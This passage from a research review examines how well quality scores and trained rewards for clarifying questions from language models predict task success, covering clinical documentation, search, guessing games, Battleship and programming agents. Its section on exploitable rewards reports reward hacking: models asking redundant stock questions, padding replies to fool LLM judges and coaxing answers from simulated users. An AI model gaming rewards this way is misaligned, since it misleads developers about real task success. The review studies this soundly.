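Hospital documentation specialists send a doctor a written question when a patient's record lacks something needed for care or billing. The Amazon researchers had a language model do this by drafting a document from a visit transcript, then repeatedly asking one question, getting an answer and revising the draft.

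They tested the loop on two tasks, using 3,000 real primary-care visits. The first task was writing the doctor's note, which they scored by the percentage of facts in the final note on file that also appeared in the draft. The second was choosing billing codes from ICD-10, a standard catalogue of diagnoses, which they scored by F1 against the codes billed for the visit. A simulated clinician with access to the transcript and the final record answered questions in at most five words.

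With limits of one, three and five questions per visit, the loop produced 21,309 question turns. The researchers recorded how much each turn changed the task score, which is the task gain of that one question. An LLM judge separately scored every question from 0 to 5 on five traits:

- criticality, or how much harm would follow from leaving the gap open
- cognitive load, or how hard the question is for the clinician to answer
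- specificity, or how narrowly the question targets one fact
- answerability, or whether the visit contains the kind of fact requested
- redundancy, or whether the draft already contains the answer

The table shows how each trait, the turn number, and the simulated clinician's confidence in the answer correlated with the gain. The last column is the square of the correlation.

| Feature | Correlation with the gain | Share of variation accounted for |
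|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | +0.164 | 2.7% |
| Cognitive load | +0.072 | 0.5% |
| Redundancy | −0.054 | 0.3% |
| Criticality | +0.052 | 0.3% |
| Turn number | −0.026 | 0.1% |
| Answerability | +0.023 | 0.1% |
| Specificity | +0.005 (not significant) | 0.0% |

These correlations are all small. If the seven features were unrelated to one another, together they would explain about 4% of the variation in the gain. Most of the correlations are statistically significant because there were so many turns, but the turns weren't independent, since the three runs covered the same visits. If that repetition cut the effective sample to a third, the correlation for answerability would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

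The strongest predictor of task gains is the simulated clinician's confidence in its answer, rather than any property of the question. The clinician was told to report a confidence of 1.0 when a fact was stated directly in the final record, 0.7 when it appeared only in the transcript and 0 when it was absent. The final record is also the answer key for the task score, so a confident answer contains information that raises the score, and the correlation is to be expected. A developer can't use confidence to choose a question, because it is known only after the answer arrives. It could help a system decide whether to revise the draft, but a real doctor's confidence would have no built-in link to the answer key.

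Cognitive load is the best predictor of task gains among the question's own traits, and it accounts for about half a percent of the variation. Questions that were harder to answer had slightly larger gains, but those gains are measured without subtracting the doctor's effort.

Answerability predicted task gains poorly, probably because of how the judge defined it. The judge gives a question the top mark if the transcript clearly contains the answer. But the model writing the draft had read the same transcript, so it often didn't need to ask. A question about something nobody had said, such as what the doctor saw during the examination, could add a new fact but would probably get a lower mark.

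### What else could explain the low correlations

Even a perfect quality score would correlate weakly with the gains from single questions. In the report example, the expected value was 0.75 points for the format question and 2 points for the recipient question. Suppose an evaluator collects many episodes, half with each question, and scores every question by its exact expected value. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.625. The gains have a standard deviation of about 4.3, because the recipient question usually saves nothing and occasionally saves 20 points. For a score that equals the expected gain, the correlation is the ratio of the two:

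r = 0.625 / 4.3 ≈ 0.15

The rubrics in the Amazon study still did worse than that, though its gains won't have had the same spread. The right comparison for 0.07 is therefore the highest correlation any score could achieve on such noisy gains, which may be far below 1.

Measuring the gain one turn at a time adds another kind of noise. In a published example based on a public dataset, the draft had one of two billing codes right, for an F1 of 50. The first answer established that this was the initial encounter for a knee injury, the second that the injury was to the joint itself, and the third that it was a sprain of a particular ligament. F1 stayed at 50 after the first two answers and rose to 100 after the third. The first question got no credit, but its answer supplied part of the correct code, which records the initial encounter.

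Range restriction, where a study includes only part of a trait's normal range, can also lower a correlation. Within a basketball team, for example, height may hardly predict who scores most, because almost all the players are tall. The model in the Amazon study had instructions to ask the single question that would most improve the draft, to avoid repeating itself, and to stop if no question would help. Across the three runs, it could have asked 27,000 questions for each task, but it asked only 9,088 for the notes and 12,221 for the codes. The data therefore leave out most of the questions that the model predicted would be useless.

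If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the effect is easy to calculate. Let r be the correlation over the full range, and u the fraction of the trait's standard deviation that remains after the selection. The study will then find

r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 if the selection halves the spread of scores. For criticality's correlation to fall from 0.5 to 0.052, the selection would have to cut its spread to about a tenth, which seems implausible. Range restriction probably made the published correlations somewhat too low, but correcting for it would not make them strong.

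Pooling two tasks can distort a correlation in either direction. The average question raised the score by 1.6 points for notes and 5.5 for billing codes, mostly because the scales differ. One fact adds 1 to 5 points to a note's completeness score, while one code changes F1 by about 10 points. In the pooled data, any trait more common in the billing-code questions will therefore appear to predict larger gains.

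Suppose coding questions average 1 point more cognitive load, and the standard deviation within each task is 1 for load and 10 for the gain. Even if load had no relationship with the gain within either task, the pooled correlation would be about 0.08, slightly more than the published 0.072. These standard deviations are invented, but they show that mixing the tasks could account for all of the second-largest figure in the table. Pooling can also hide a real relationship if a trait helps in only one task. Calculating the correlations separately for each task would avoid both problems.

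Finally, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the drafts and the questions, answered as the clinician, graded the questions and scored the results. Clinical experts helped develop the rubrics, but nobody checked the model's grades against human ones. The researchers warn that the model may favour its own work, which could inflate the results. It might also give most of its own questions similar grades, which would narrow the range of grades further.

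### Questions that did harm

The task score fell after the question in 1,834 turns (9%). The researchers had a language model sort these turns by what was wrong with the question and with the answer. The most common fault in the questions was redundancy (39%). Another 23% asked for more detail than the visit could support, and 14% tried to turn non-medical circumstances into a diagnosis. Of the answers, 40% contained nothing new, but the model rewrote the draft anyway, and 32% added a detail that the source didn't support.

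A sensible question can make the revised note worse. In one example from the public data, the model asked what dose of Norvasc, a blood-pressure drug, the patient was taking. The question is specific, easy to answer and medically relevant. The simulated clinician replied that there was no information on this, and the completeness of the revised note fell from 63.9% to 61.1%.

An ideal reasoner would ignore a reply that adds no new information, and the loop could do the same by leaving the draft unchanged. This would prevent at most 40% of the harmful turns, reducing their share from about 9% to 5%.

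The sorting covered only turns in which the score fell, so the high share of redundant questions among them doesn't show that redundant questions usually do harm. Many redundant questions in other turns probably changed nothing, which would fit the weak correlation of −0.054. As with LHAW's failure labels, a model asked to explain a bad result may also identify faults it would miss after a good one.

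### Notes and billing codes need different questions

The average results show that the questions helped much more with codes than with notes:

| Questions allowed per visit | Note completeness | Billing-code F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| Final record supplied | 97.4 | 88.2 |

If the last row is treated as the complete request, five questions recovered 23% of the loss for codes and only 4% for notes. Yet in an audit by a language model, about 47% of the facts missing from the notes were of a kind that a clinician could have supplied in a short answer. The gain was probably limited because the model often stopped before reaching its limit and because five words rarely hold more than one or two facts.

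The researchers also tested how hard the questions needed to be. They replayed the runs with a five-question limit and stopped each run at the first question whose cognitive load exceeded a cap. For notes, a cap of 2 kept almost all the gain. A question at that level asks for one remembered fact, such as a drug's dose. For codes, results kept improving up to a cap of 4, which allows questions with several close technical options, such as which part of a torn meniscus is damaged.

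This procedure exaggerates the value of hard questions, because stopping at a hard question also removes any easier questions that would have followed. But the difference between the tasks is plausible, since billing codes depend on fine distinctions that a note can leave out. A rubric that rewards easy questions would work for notes but penalize many of the questions needed for coding. The result also suggests that pooling isn't the only reason for the positive correlation with cognitive load.

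### Ratings that agree with other ratings

Correlations look much better when the standard is another rating. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *AGENT-CQ*, had three differently prompted copies of GPT-4o grade clarifying questions for web searches from 1 to 10. These are the rank correlations between each trait and the grade for overall quality:

| Trait | Rank correlation with overall quality |
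|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.90 |
| Clarification (asks for what is missing) | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 0.85 |
| Staying on topic | 0.81 |
| Specificity | 0.73 |
| Complexity | 0.08 |

Specificity has a correlation of 0.73 here and 0.005 in the Amazon study. The studies used different tasks and judges, but most of the gap probably comes from what specificity was compared with. In *AGENT-CQ*, the same judges graded both the individual traits and overall quality, and their definition of overall quality was a joint assessment of all the other traits. The correlations therefore show which traits the judges weighted most heavily. "Usefulness" was also the judges' guess about how much an answer would help.

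Siro and colleagues also measured an outcome by feeding the questions and answers to search systems. A longer journal version by Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), also titled *AGENT-CQ*, repeats this with more search systems. In that version, average usefulness was 8.4 for questions from GPT-4 run at several temperatures with the weaker candidates filtered out, about 4.6 for questions from GPT-4 with a plain prompt, and 4.2 for questions from people. Crowd workers who ranked five sources also put the filtered GPT-4 questions first and the human ones last.

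The next table gives the nDCG@10 search scores when a language model answered all the questions. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. BM25 is an older method that matches words, and the other three use neural networks.

| Search method | GPT-4, varied | GPT-4, plain prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.280 |
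| BERT | 0.498 | 0.462 | 0.385 |
| T5 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.629 |
| Llama | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.622 |

The top-rated questions came first or tied for first with every method. That is some evidence for the ratings, though with only three sources, any given one would come first by chance a third of the time. The order also depends on the measure. When only the first five results were counted, the human questions did best with the Llama method (0.509) and the top-rated ones did worst (0.415).

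The sizes of the differences don't match either. The judges rated the two sets of GPT-4 questions almost 4 points apart, but T5 did equally well with both. They rated the plain GPT-4 questions and the human ones only 0.4 points apart, which was where T5 and Llama differed most.

The BERT result for human questions may not be comparable with the others. The journal version also reports mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document. If both measures use the same relevance labels, this can't be lower than the share of searches that rank a relevant document first. Yet it is lower in every row of the published results except the two for human questions with BERT, so the researchers may have calculated those two differently.

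Results also depended on who answered the questions. In the 2024 version, human questions with human answers had the best BM25 result, 0.246, against 0.214 for the top-rated GPT-4 questions. When a language model answered the human questions, their score fell to 0.215. In the journal version, human questions with human answers scored 0.296, and the top-rated questions scored 0.298.

Raters had judged the human and language model answers to be about equally good, with a slight preference for the model's, but the human answers usually produced better searches. Siro and colleagues think this is partly because people reuse more words from the original query. Raters would have little reason to reward this reuse, even though BM25 depends on it.

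These experiments compare sources of questions but don't report a search using the original query alone, so they don't measure task gain. The search systems also received the text of the question along with the answer. The top-rated questions averaged 16 words and usually listed several options, while the human ones averaged 10 words and mostly asked for a yes or no. The options may have improved the search whatever the user replied. Running the search with the question and no answer would show how much of the difference comes from the question's text.

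The GPT-4 questions date from before 2025. The journal version adds ratings of GPT-5.1 questions about rules and eligibility. These ratings are again higher than those for human questions, but the journal version doesn't measure any outcome for the GPT-5.1 questions.

### Guessing games before current assistants

Researchers had earlier compared dialogue quality with task success in small neural networks that played guessing games. In GuessWhat, one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify the object in a photograph that the other has in mind. Shekhar and colleagues (2019) reported that a model's success at this game did not correlate with the quality of its dialogues. Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, extended the comparison to two more games and found a rank correlation below 0.15.

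Quality in these studies meant resemblance to human language. Testoni and Bernardi combined measures of vocabulary, repetition and shared words with human dialogues into one score, where 0 means no difference from people. Nothing in this score measures whether a question narrowed down the candidates. These are their results for GuessWhat:

| Model's training | Games won | Games with a repeated question | Difference from human language |
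|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.2% | 65.0% | 0.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.3% | 96.5% | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 59.1% | 36.8% | 0.36 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning repeated a question in almost every game and still won more often than the supervised one. A repeated question wastes a turn, but these models always asked eight questions, so they could waste a few and still win.

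Testoni and Bernardi also found that the supervised model's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.6% when its guessing component was given human dialogues instead of the model's own. Replacing the human answers with machine answers lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the questions. The language score mostly failed to measure what made the human questions better. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference, since the model did worse in games where people had used rare words such as "toothpick".

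In GuessWhich, another of the games, no quality score could have predicted success very well. The guesser had to pick one of 2,000 images and received a detailed caption before asking any questions. Its performance stayed flat from the first question to the last, so the dialogue hardly affected the result.

### Information gain in Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) tested information gain directly in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*. They had people and language models play a cooperative version of Battleship on an 8 × 8 board. A "captain" can fire up to 40 shots at hidden ships and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. Each game gets an F1 score, which is high when the captain hits most of the ship squares and wastes few shots.

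The researchers translated each question into a small program and ran it on many boards consistent with what the captain knew. They calculated the information gain from the share of boards where the answer was "yes". The gain is highest when that share is one half, where it reaches 0.531 bits instead of 1 because the calculation assumes that 10% of answers are wrong.

They then had the models propose up to ten questions per turn and chose the one with the highest information gain. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. It also nearly eliminated questions that could reveal nothing, which had made up 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. But the two models' F1 rose by only 0.021 to 0.026.

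Because the researchers changed the questions and left the captain's other decisions to the same model, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Grand and colleagues suspect that the weaker models couldn't turn the answers into good shots. Two further changes support this. One chose each shot by calculating which square was most likely to contain a ship. The other decided whether to ask at all, by comparing two probabilities:

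ask if 0.95 × (expected chance of a hit after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

If the best available shot has a 40% chance of hitting and an answer would raise that to 50% on average, the captain asks the question, because 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%, which is more than 40%. This rule is close to using the expected value of a question minus a small penalty, whereas information gain also counts uncertainty about squares that the captain won't fire at next. With all three changes, F1 rose from 0.367 to 0.764 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.450 to 0.782 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without any of them.

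Information gain looks like a much better predictor of performance when different players are compared. People and GPT-5 asked more informative questions than the two weaker models and also played better. But they were also better at using the answers, so the comparison can't show that their questions caused the better play.

An evaluator could conclude that asking more questions helps or hurts, depending on which players are in the sample. Among pairs of human players, those who asked more questions did better, with a correlation of 0.684. The relationship reverses across player types, since people and GPT-5 averaged about 8 questions per game while the weaker models averaged more than 14.

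### Agreement by study

The table lists the comparisons between a quality score and a task result, including four from earlier sections. It leaves out the correlations between ratings in *AGENT-CQ* because they don't involve a task result.

| Level | Study | Quality score | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* | Five rubric traits | Change in note or code score | r from −0.05 to 0.07 |
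| Question | Zhang and Choi | Estimated information gain | Whether the answer helped | 0.50–0.63, where 0.5 is chance |
| Question, by experiment | Grand and colleagues | Information gain, raised by up to 0.227 bits | F1 in Battleship | F1 rose by 0.02–0.03 |
| Mixed | Testoni and Bernardi | Similarity to human language | Success in three games | Rank correlation below 0.15 |
| System | Siro and colleagues | Ratings of three sources of questions | Search results | Top-rated source usually first, order of the others varies |
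| System | Feng and Lipani | BLEU and ROUGE, four systems | Correct final answers | Same order |
| System | Tao and colleagues | Question accuracy, ten models | Final accuracy | Rank correlation about 0 |
| System | Tao and colleagues | Detection F1, ten models | Final accuracy | Rank correlation about 0.94 |
| System | Grand and colleagues | Information gain, people and three models | F1 in Battleship | Stronger players higher on both |

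## Training experiments: rewarding question quality or task outcome

Correlation studies can only examine the questions that systems already ask, while training changes what they ask. If a quality score is a good stand-in for the task outcome, a model that learns to raise the score should also complete more tasks. This is a demanding test because training pushes the model towards whatever questions score highest, including ones the score's designers didn't anticipate.

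Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes several questions for each request, a reward function scores them, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. The reward can be a quality score, an outcome score or a mixture of the two.

### How CLARITI's reward works

CLARITI is the question-writing model in *Asking What Matters*, the study of programming agents by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. Its reward is a quality score, but the researchers used outcome data to design part of that score.

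They first sorted the information a software issue can lack into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the fault, version or environment, and external references. GPT-5 marked which categories each of 500 real issues contained and wrote three shortened versions of each issue, each omitting a different set of categories. A programming agent then attempted 700 of the shortened issues without asking any questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

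To estimate how strongly each category was linked to success, the researchers fitted a model that predicted success from the categories present, and calculated Shapley values from its predictions. A Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S + i) − v(S)]

Here v is the predicted success rate, and S is the set of categories already in the issue when category i is added. Suppose the predicted rate is 20% with neither error nor version information, 32% with only error information, 24% with only version information and 40% with both. Error information adds 12 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 14. Version information adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the full 20-point improvement.

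In the real data, error information had the highest average value (0.183), almost twice that of implementation details (0.098). The corresponding reward weights range from 0.34 for error information to 0.065 for external references. These weights are rough because the categories' confidence intervals overlap and the researchers averaged absolute values, which don't show whether a category raised or lowered the prediction. A category that misled the agent could therefore get a high weight.

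The reward has four parts, which an LLM judge scores for each set of questions:

- non-redundancy, the share of questions whose answers are not already in the shortened issue
- diversity, the share that don't closely resemble other questions, either in the same set or in sets for other issues
- answerability, the share whose answers appear in the complete issue
- relevance, the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about

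reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The judge checks the parts in this order, and a set of questions that fails any check gets no reward. The order matters because the answer to a redundant question also appears in the complete issue. Without the non-redundancy check, the model could raise its answerability score by asking about things it had just read. Every part is a share or an average, so the model gains nothing from padding a set with questions.

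The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples of good questions, then trained it with the reward on 1,000 other issues. They didn't reward success directly because that would require too many full agent runs. If training sampled eight sets of questions per issue, for example, a single pass over the 1,000 issues would take 8,000 runs. The model would also learn nothing from many of those runs. The agent fails on more than half of the issues even when they are complete, so all eight sets would often score zero, and this kind of reinforcement learning uses only the differences in score within a group.

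### CLARITI's results

The test used 250 shortened issues from different software projects, with a simulated user that answered using the complete issue. The table includes the fine-tuned model CLARITI started from and two versions trained without part of the reward.

| Source of the questions | Success | Answerability | Relevance | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – | 0 |
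| Fine-tuned model only | 24.2% | 0.382 | 0.583 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 0.613 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 0.576 | 5.2 |
| CLARITI without relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 0.596 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 0.580 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 0.622 | 3.0 |
| No questions, complete issue | 41.6% | – | – | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three issues, 92 to 89, which is far too small a difference to show that its questions led to better results. The saving in questions is much clearer, since a user would answer about three per issue instead of five and get roughly the same result. However, GPT-5 was prompted but not trained for this task, so telling it to ask only its three most important questions might have closed much of the gap.

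CLARITI's headline result is 88% of the complete-issue score, but an agent that asks no questions already reaches 54%. CLARITI recovers 75% of the performance lost when issues are incomplete, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

The questions changed in the direction the reward encouraged. CLARITI asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first requested screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces were explicit in the typesetting code or came from the typesetting program's spacing rules, which few people reporting the fault could have answered. On another issue, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

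### Agreement within the CLARITI experiment

Neither answerability nor relevance alone correctly ranks the six question writers by task success. The rank correlation with success, calculated from the table, is about 0.09 for answerability and 0.26 for relevance. The version trained without the relevance reward had the highest answerability, 0.390, but solved 32.0% of the issues. The fine-tuned model had the second-highest answerability, 0.382, but the lowest success rate, 24.2%. (That isn't a whole number of issues out of 250, so this model may have been tested slightly differently.)

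Still, reinforcement learning on the combined reward raised success from 24.2% to 36.8%. This is good evidence that a quality reward can improve outcomes when its designers have measured what matters for the task. Answerability fell slightly during the training, so a developer tracking only that score would have concluded the model was getting worse.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues take the 24.4% for the version without the answerability reward as confirmation that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context, but that can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying the published averages suggests that, for each issue, this version asked about 1.6 questions that the judge didn't count as answerable. GPT-5 asked about 3.2 such questions per issue and solved far more issues. Because there is only one result per version, luck in training could also account for some of the gap.

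### Rewarding information gain

A reward can also measure how much an answer reveals, without any rubric. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, tried this with agents that use tools to handle customer requests, such as changing an order. A separate small model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each tool call and either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is

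R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, q, a) − log P(G | x)]

Here G is a written description of what the customer wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, q is the question and a is the answer. P is the probability that a language model assigns to G. Unlike the information gain formula, this reward uses only the answer actually given, and it can be negative. Staying silent earns zero. The reward doesn't require running the task to its end, so it is still a quality score, though an unusual one because it depends on the answer and the true goal.

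In one published example, a customer wants to exchange her black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking whether she still wants the exchange earns a reward of −0.05, because her reply repeats what she already said. Asking how she wants to pay earns 0.65, because her reply contains the gift card's ID.

The example also suggests a weakness. A model has almost no chance of guessing an ID, so revealing one makes the description much more probable. A reply like "no, not the client" would change the probability far less, though it might prevent a much worse mistake.

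The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B as a clarifier on 500 retail conversations. They also trained the same model with a reward from an LLM judge, which ranked and scored questions for quality and relevance. For a third version, the reward was the probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it. They tested the versions on 115 other retail tasks and on 50 tasks from the airline domain, which none of them had trained on.

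| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| LLM judge reward | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Goal probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Information gain reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, full request given at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

Clarifiers trained with the judge's reward and with the information gain reward did equally well on retail tasks, but on airline tasks the agent did worse with the judge-trained clarifier than with no clarifier. Both clarifiers started from the same model, so this is direct evidence that rewarding judged quality can lower task success in a new domain. The evidence is thin, however, because the airline gap is fewer than five tasks, and the clarifier trained with the information gain reward beat having no clarifier by about two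 tasks in each domain.

The agent in these runs, Qwen3-8B, was so weak that even giving it the full request raised its average success only from 15.4% to 18%. That left little room for good questions to improve its results. Results with other agents are more convincing. The trained clarifier raised average success for all five agents tested, from 23.6% to 27.3% overall, with about 1.2 clarifier turns per task. An untrained 8B clarifier did just as well with DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent whose average success rose most, but it took 2.7 turns per task instead of 0.7.

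Some failures were unrelated to the question's wording. In one, a customer allowed up to $600 for a cabin upgrade without saying whether that limit applied to the upgrade alone or to the total price. The clarifier asked only after the agent had made the upgrade.

### Rewarding judged quality

*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) trained models on separate attributes of a question, much like the traits in a rating rubric. Its method, ALFA, uses three general attributes (clarity, focus and answerability) and three medical ones (accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and wording that doesn't steer towards one diagnosis). The researchers collected follow-up questions from an online health forum and had a language model rewrite each one to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. The models then learned to prefer the better versions, using a reward that didn't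 include any diagnosis.

They scored both the questions and the task outcome. The quality score is the win rate, or how often GPT-4o preferred a model's questions to those of the untrained model. The outcome score is accuracy on 302 multiple-choice medical tasks, in which the trained model questions a simulated patient and a separate model then chooses an answer. These are the results for the 3B models, some trained directly on pairs of questions (DPO) and others trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on the pairs (PPO).

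| Training | Win rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| Imitating human questions | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| One overall "better or worse" attribute | 65.9% | 83.8% |
| ALFA, DPO, one model per attribute, then merged | 65.0% | 87.7% |
| ALFA, PPO, one model per attribute, then merged | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| ALFA, DPO, all attributes mixed | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| ALFA, PPO, all attributes mixed | 97.3% | 84.8% |
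| ALFA, PPO, merged reward models | 98.0% | 84.4% |

Models whose questions were rated better also made much better diagnoses, up to a win rate of about 65%. Above that, higher win rates didn't bring better diagnoses. The model with a 98% win rate got ten fewer tasks right than the best model, whose win rate was 65%. The rank correlation between win rate and accuracy is 0.33 across all eight rows and −0.9 across the five ALFA models, though chance could explain the small differences in accuracy among those five.

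Medical experts also preferred the 98% model's questions 86.3% of the time, so the result is probably not mainly due to the PPO models learning to exploit flaws in GPT-4o's judgments. Li, Mun and colleagues attribute it to the outcome measure. The simulated patient has only the information that people had asked about on the forum, so it can't answer a better question about something else. The model that chooses the diagnosis also scored only 86.75% with complete information, which left little room for improvement. If this explanation is right, a real patient might have benefited from the higher-rated questions.

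Experts also gave the same win rate, 59.4%, to the 3B model trained on one overall attribute and the 3B model trained on six. But the model trained on six got 12 more tasks right. Training on the three general attributes gave 81.8% accuracy, and training on the three medical ones gave 86.1%. Leaving out the attribute about steering wording lowered accuracy the most, to 81.8%, and leaving out clarity lowered it the least, to 85.1%. A generic rubric therefore captured some of what makes a question useful, but less than one written for the task.

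*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for rewarding judged question quality. Its reward combined a format check on the output with an LLM judge's scores for traits such as relevance, clarity and specificity, and did not reward completing the task. The success rate on a benchmark of tasks such as restaurant bookings still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%.

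Better questions may explain only part of this gain. The format check gave full marks only to outputs that contained a clarifying question, so the model may also have learned to ask more often. The researchers built the training conversations from dialogues in the same benchmark, which could have taught the model what these bookings require. Booking tasks also suit a quality reward unusually well, because a missing detail such as the date nearly always matters.

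### Rewarding the final answer

The nearest thing to training one model both ways is an experiment with older models by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. For each trivia question, many of them ambiguous, a fine-tuned model wrote six candidate clarifying questions. The researchers ranked the same candidates in three ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each ranking:

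- A general reward model, trained on preferences between single replies, scored each question as it stood.
- Simulated users with different meanings in mind answered each question, and the score was the probability of the correct answers after their replies.
- The same simulated users answered, and the score was the share of them who then received the correct answer.

The table gives F1 for the final answers. For each base model, the same separate model produced the answers for all the rankings.

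| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without asking | 21.4 | 24.8 | 21.4 |
| Asks, before training on rankings | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| General reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Probability of correct answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Correct final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by final answers beat ranking by the general reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points with all three base models. The general reward model barely helped two of them. Because only the ranking differed, this is strong evidence that rewarding outcomes works better than rewarding general preferences. It doesn't show that rewarding outcomes works better than using a good rubric, since the reward model had no criteria for clarifying questions. The outcome reward also had an advantage because it measured almost the same thing as the test.

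Another version could choose between asking and answering. When both did equally well in training, the ranking favoured answering directly, which acts as a very small penalty for asking. With Llama 2, this version asked about 56% of the time and had an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random at the same rate. A separate model trained to predict when clarification would help matched human labels of ambiguity more often (59.0%, against 53.7%) but led to a slightly lower F1 of 23.9.

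More recent work combines the two kinds of reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards the final answer's F1, adds an information gain term for each question, and adjusts the total according to whether the model should have asked. The adjustment adds 0.3 if the model asks about a request labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if it asks about a clear request or answers an ambiguous one directly. Answering a clear request directly leaves the total unchanged.

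On questions about financial tables, reinforcement learning raised a 7B model's F1 from 0.581 after fine-tuning to 0.795. The fine-tuned model never asked questions, but after reinforcement learning it asked questions about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Removing the information gain term made answers worse on the tasks where the model asked. Removing the bonus made it ask about far fewer ambiguous requests, even though the reward still depended on the final answer. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only the questions a model asks, and this model asked almost none at the start.

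*AgentAsk* (2025) addresses a similar problem for agents that ask each other questions. Its reward is based at first on individual questions and gradually gives more weight to the success of the whole task, so frequent feedback can guide the model while it learns to ask.

None of these experiments trains the same agent once on a rubric written for clarifying questions and once on success in full tasks. Deng and colleagues compared a judge with information gain, and Zhang and colleagues used short trivia answers, which are easy to produce. Training CLARITI's 8B model on the programming agent's test results would provide this comparison, perhaps using a few hundred issues that the agent can solve when their descriptions are complete.

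### What each reward invites a model to exploit

Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that without the non-redundancy check, their model turned statements into questions. Told that a build failed with exit code 1, it would ask what the exit code was. When they fixed only that problem, the model settled on stock questions about versions and steps to reproduce the fault, which score reasonably well on almost any issue.

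Models can also learn to exploit LLM judges. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write the next turn of a conversation, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns and add unnecessary clarifying questions. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but the length reward led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the judge during training.

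The information gain reward failed in a different way. In early runs, Deng and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user that answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. They then trained it with a stricter simulated user that answered such questions with "No, that's all", and went back to the original one for the tests.

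An outcome reward wouldn't have closed that loophole. The vague question obtained the missing information in the simulation, so the agent would have completed more tasks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar problem with tool-using agents in general. It compared training with two simulated users, one whose replies varied little and one whose replies varied more. With the predictable user, rewards rose faster and higher, but the agent became worse at the tasks themselves because it had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that particular user.

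A simulated user that knows the correct answer creates an even simpler loophole, since the model can ask for the answer. In their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues counted any reply that contained the answer as a failure. To stop a model from asking indefinitely, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) proposes shrinking the final reward with every additional step.

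A developer can fairly easily detect when a model exploits a quality reward by running the tasks and seeing that success hasn't risen with the score. Exploiting a simulated user is harder to detect. If training and testing use the same simulated user, both the reward and the measured success go up, and the problem appears only when somebody else answers the questions.

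## Studies of real users

Simulated users answer every question, but real people can ignore a question, misread it or give up. Most studies that measured real users' behavior date from 2020 to 2023 and involve search engines, where the question appears above the results and users can scroll past it. A question is harder to ignore when an assistant has stopped work until it gets a reply, so these results may not apply directly to assistants.

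### Controlled studies of web search

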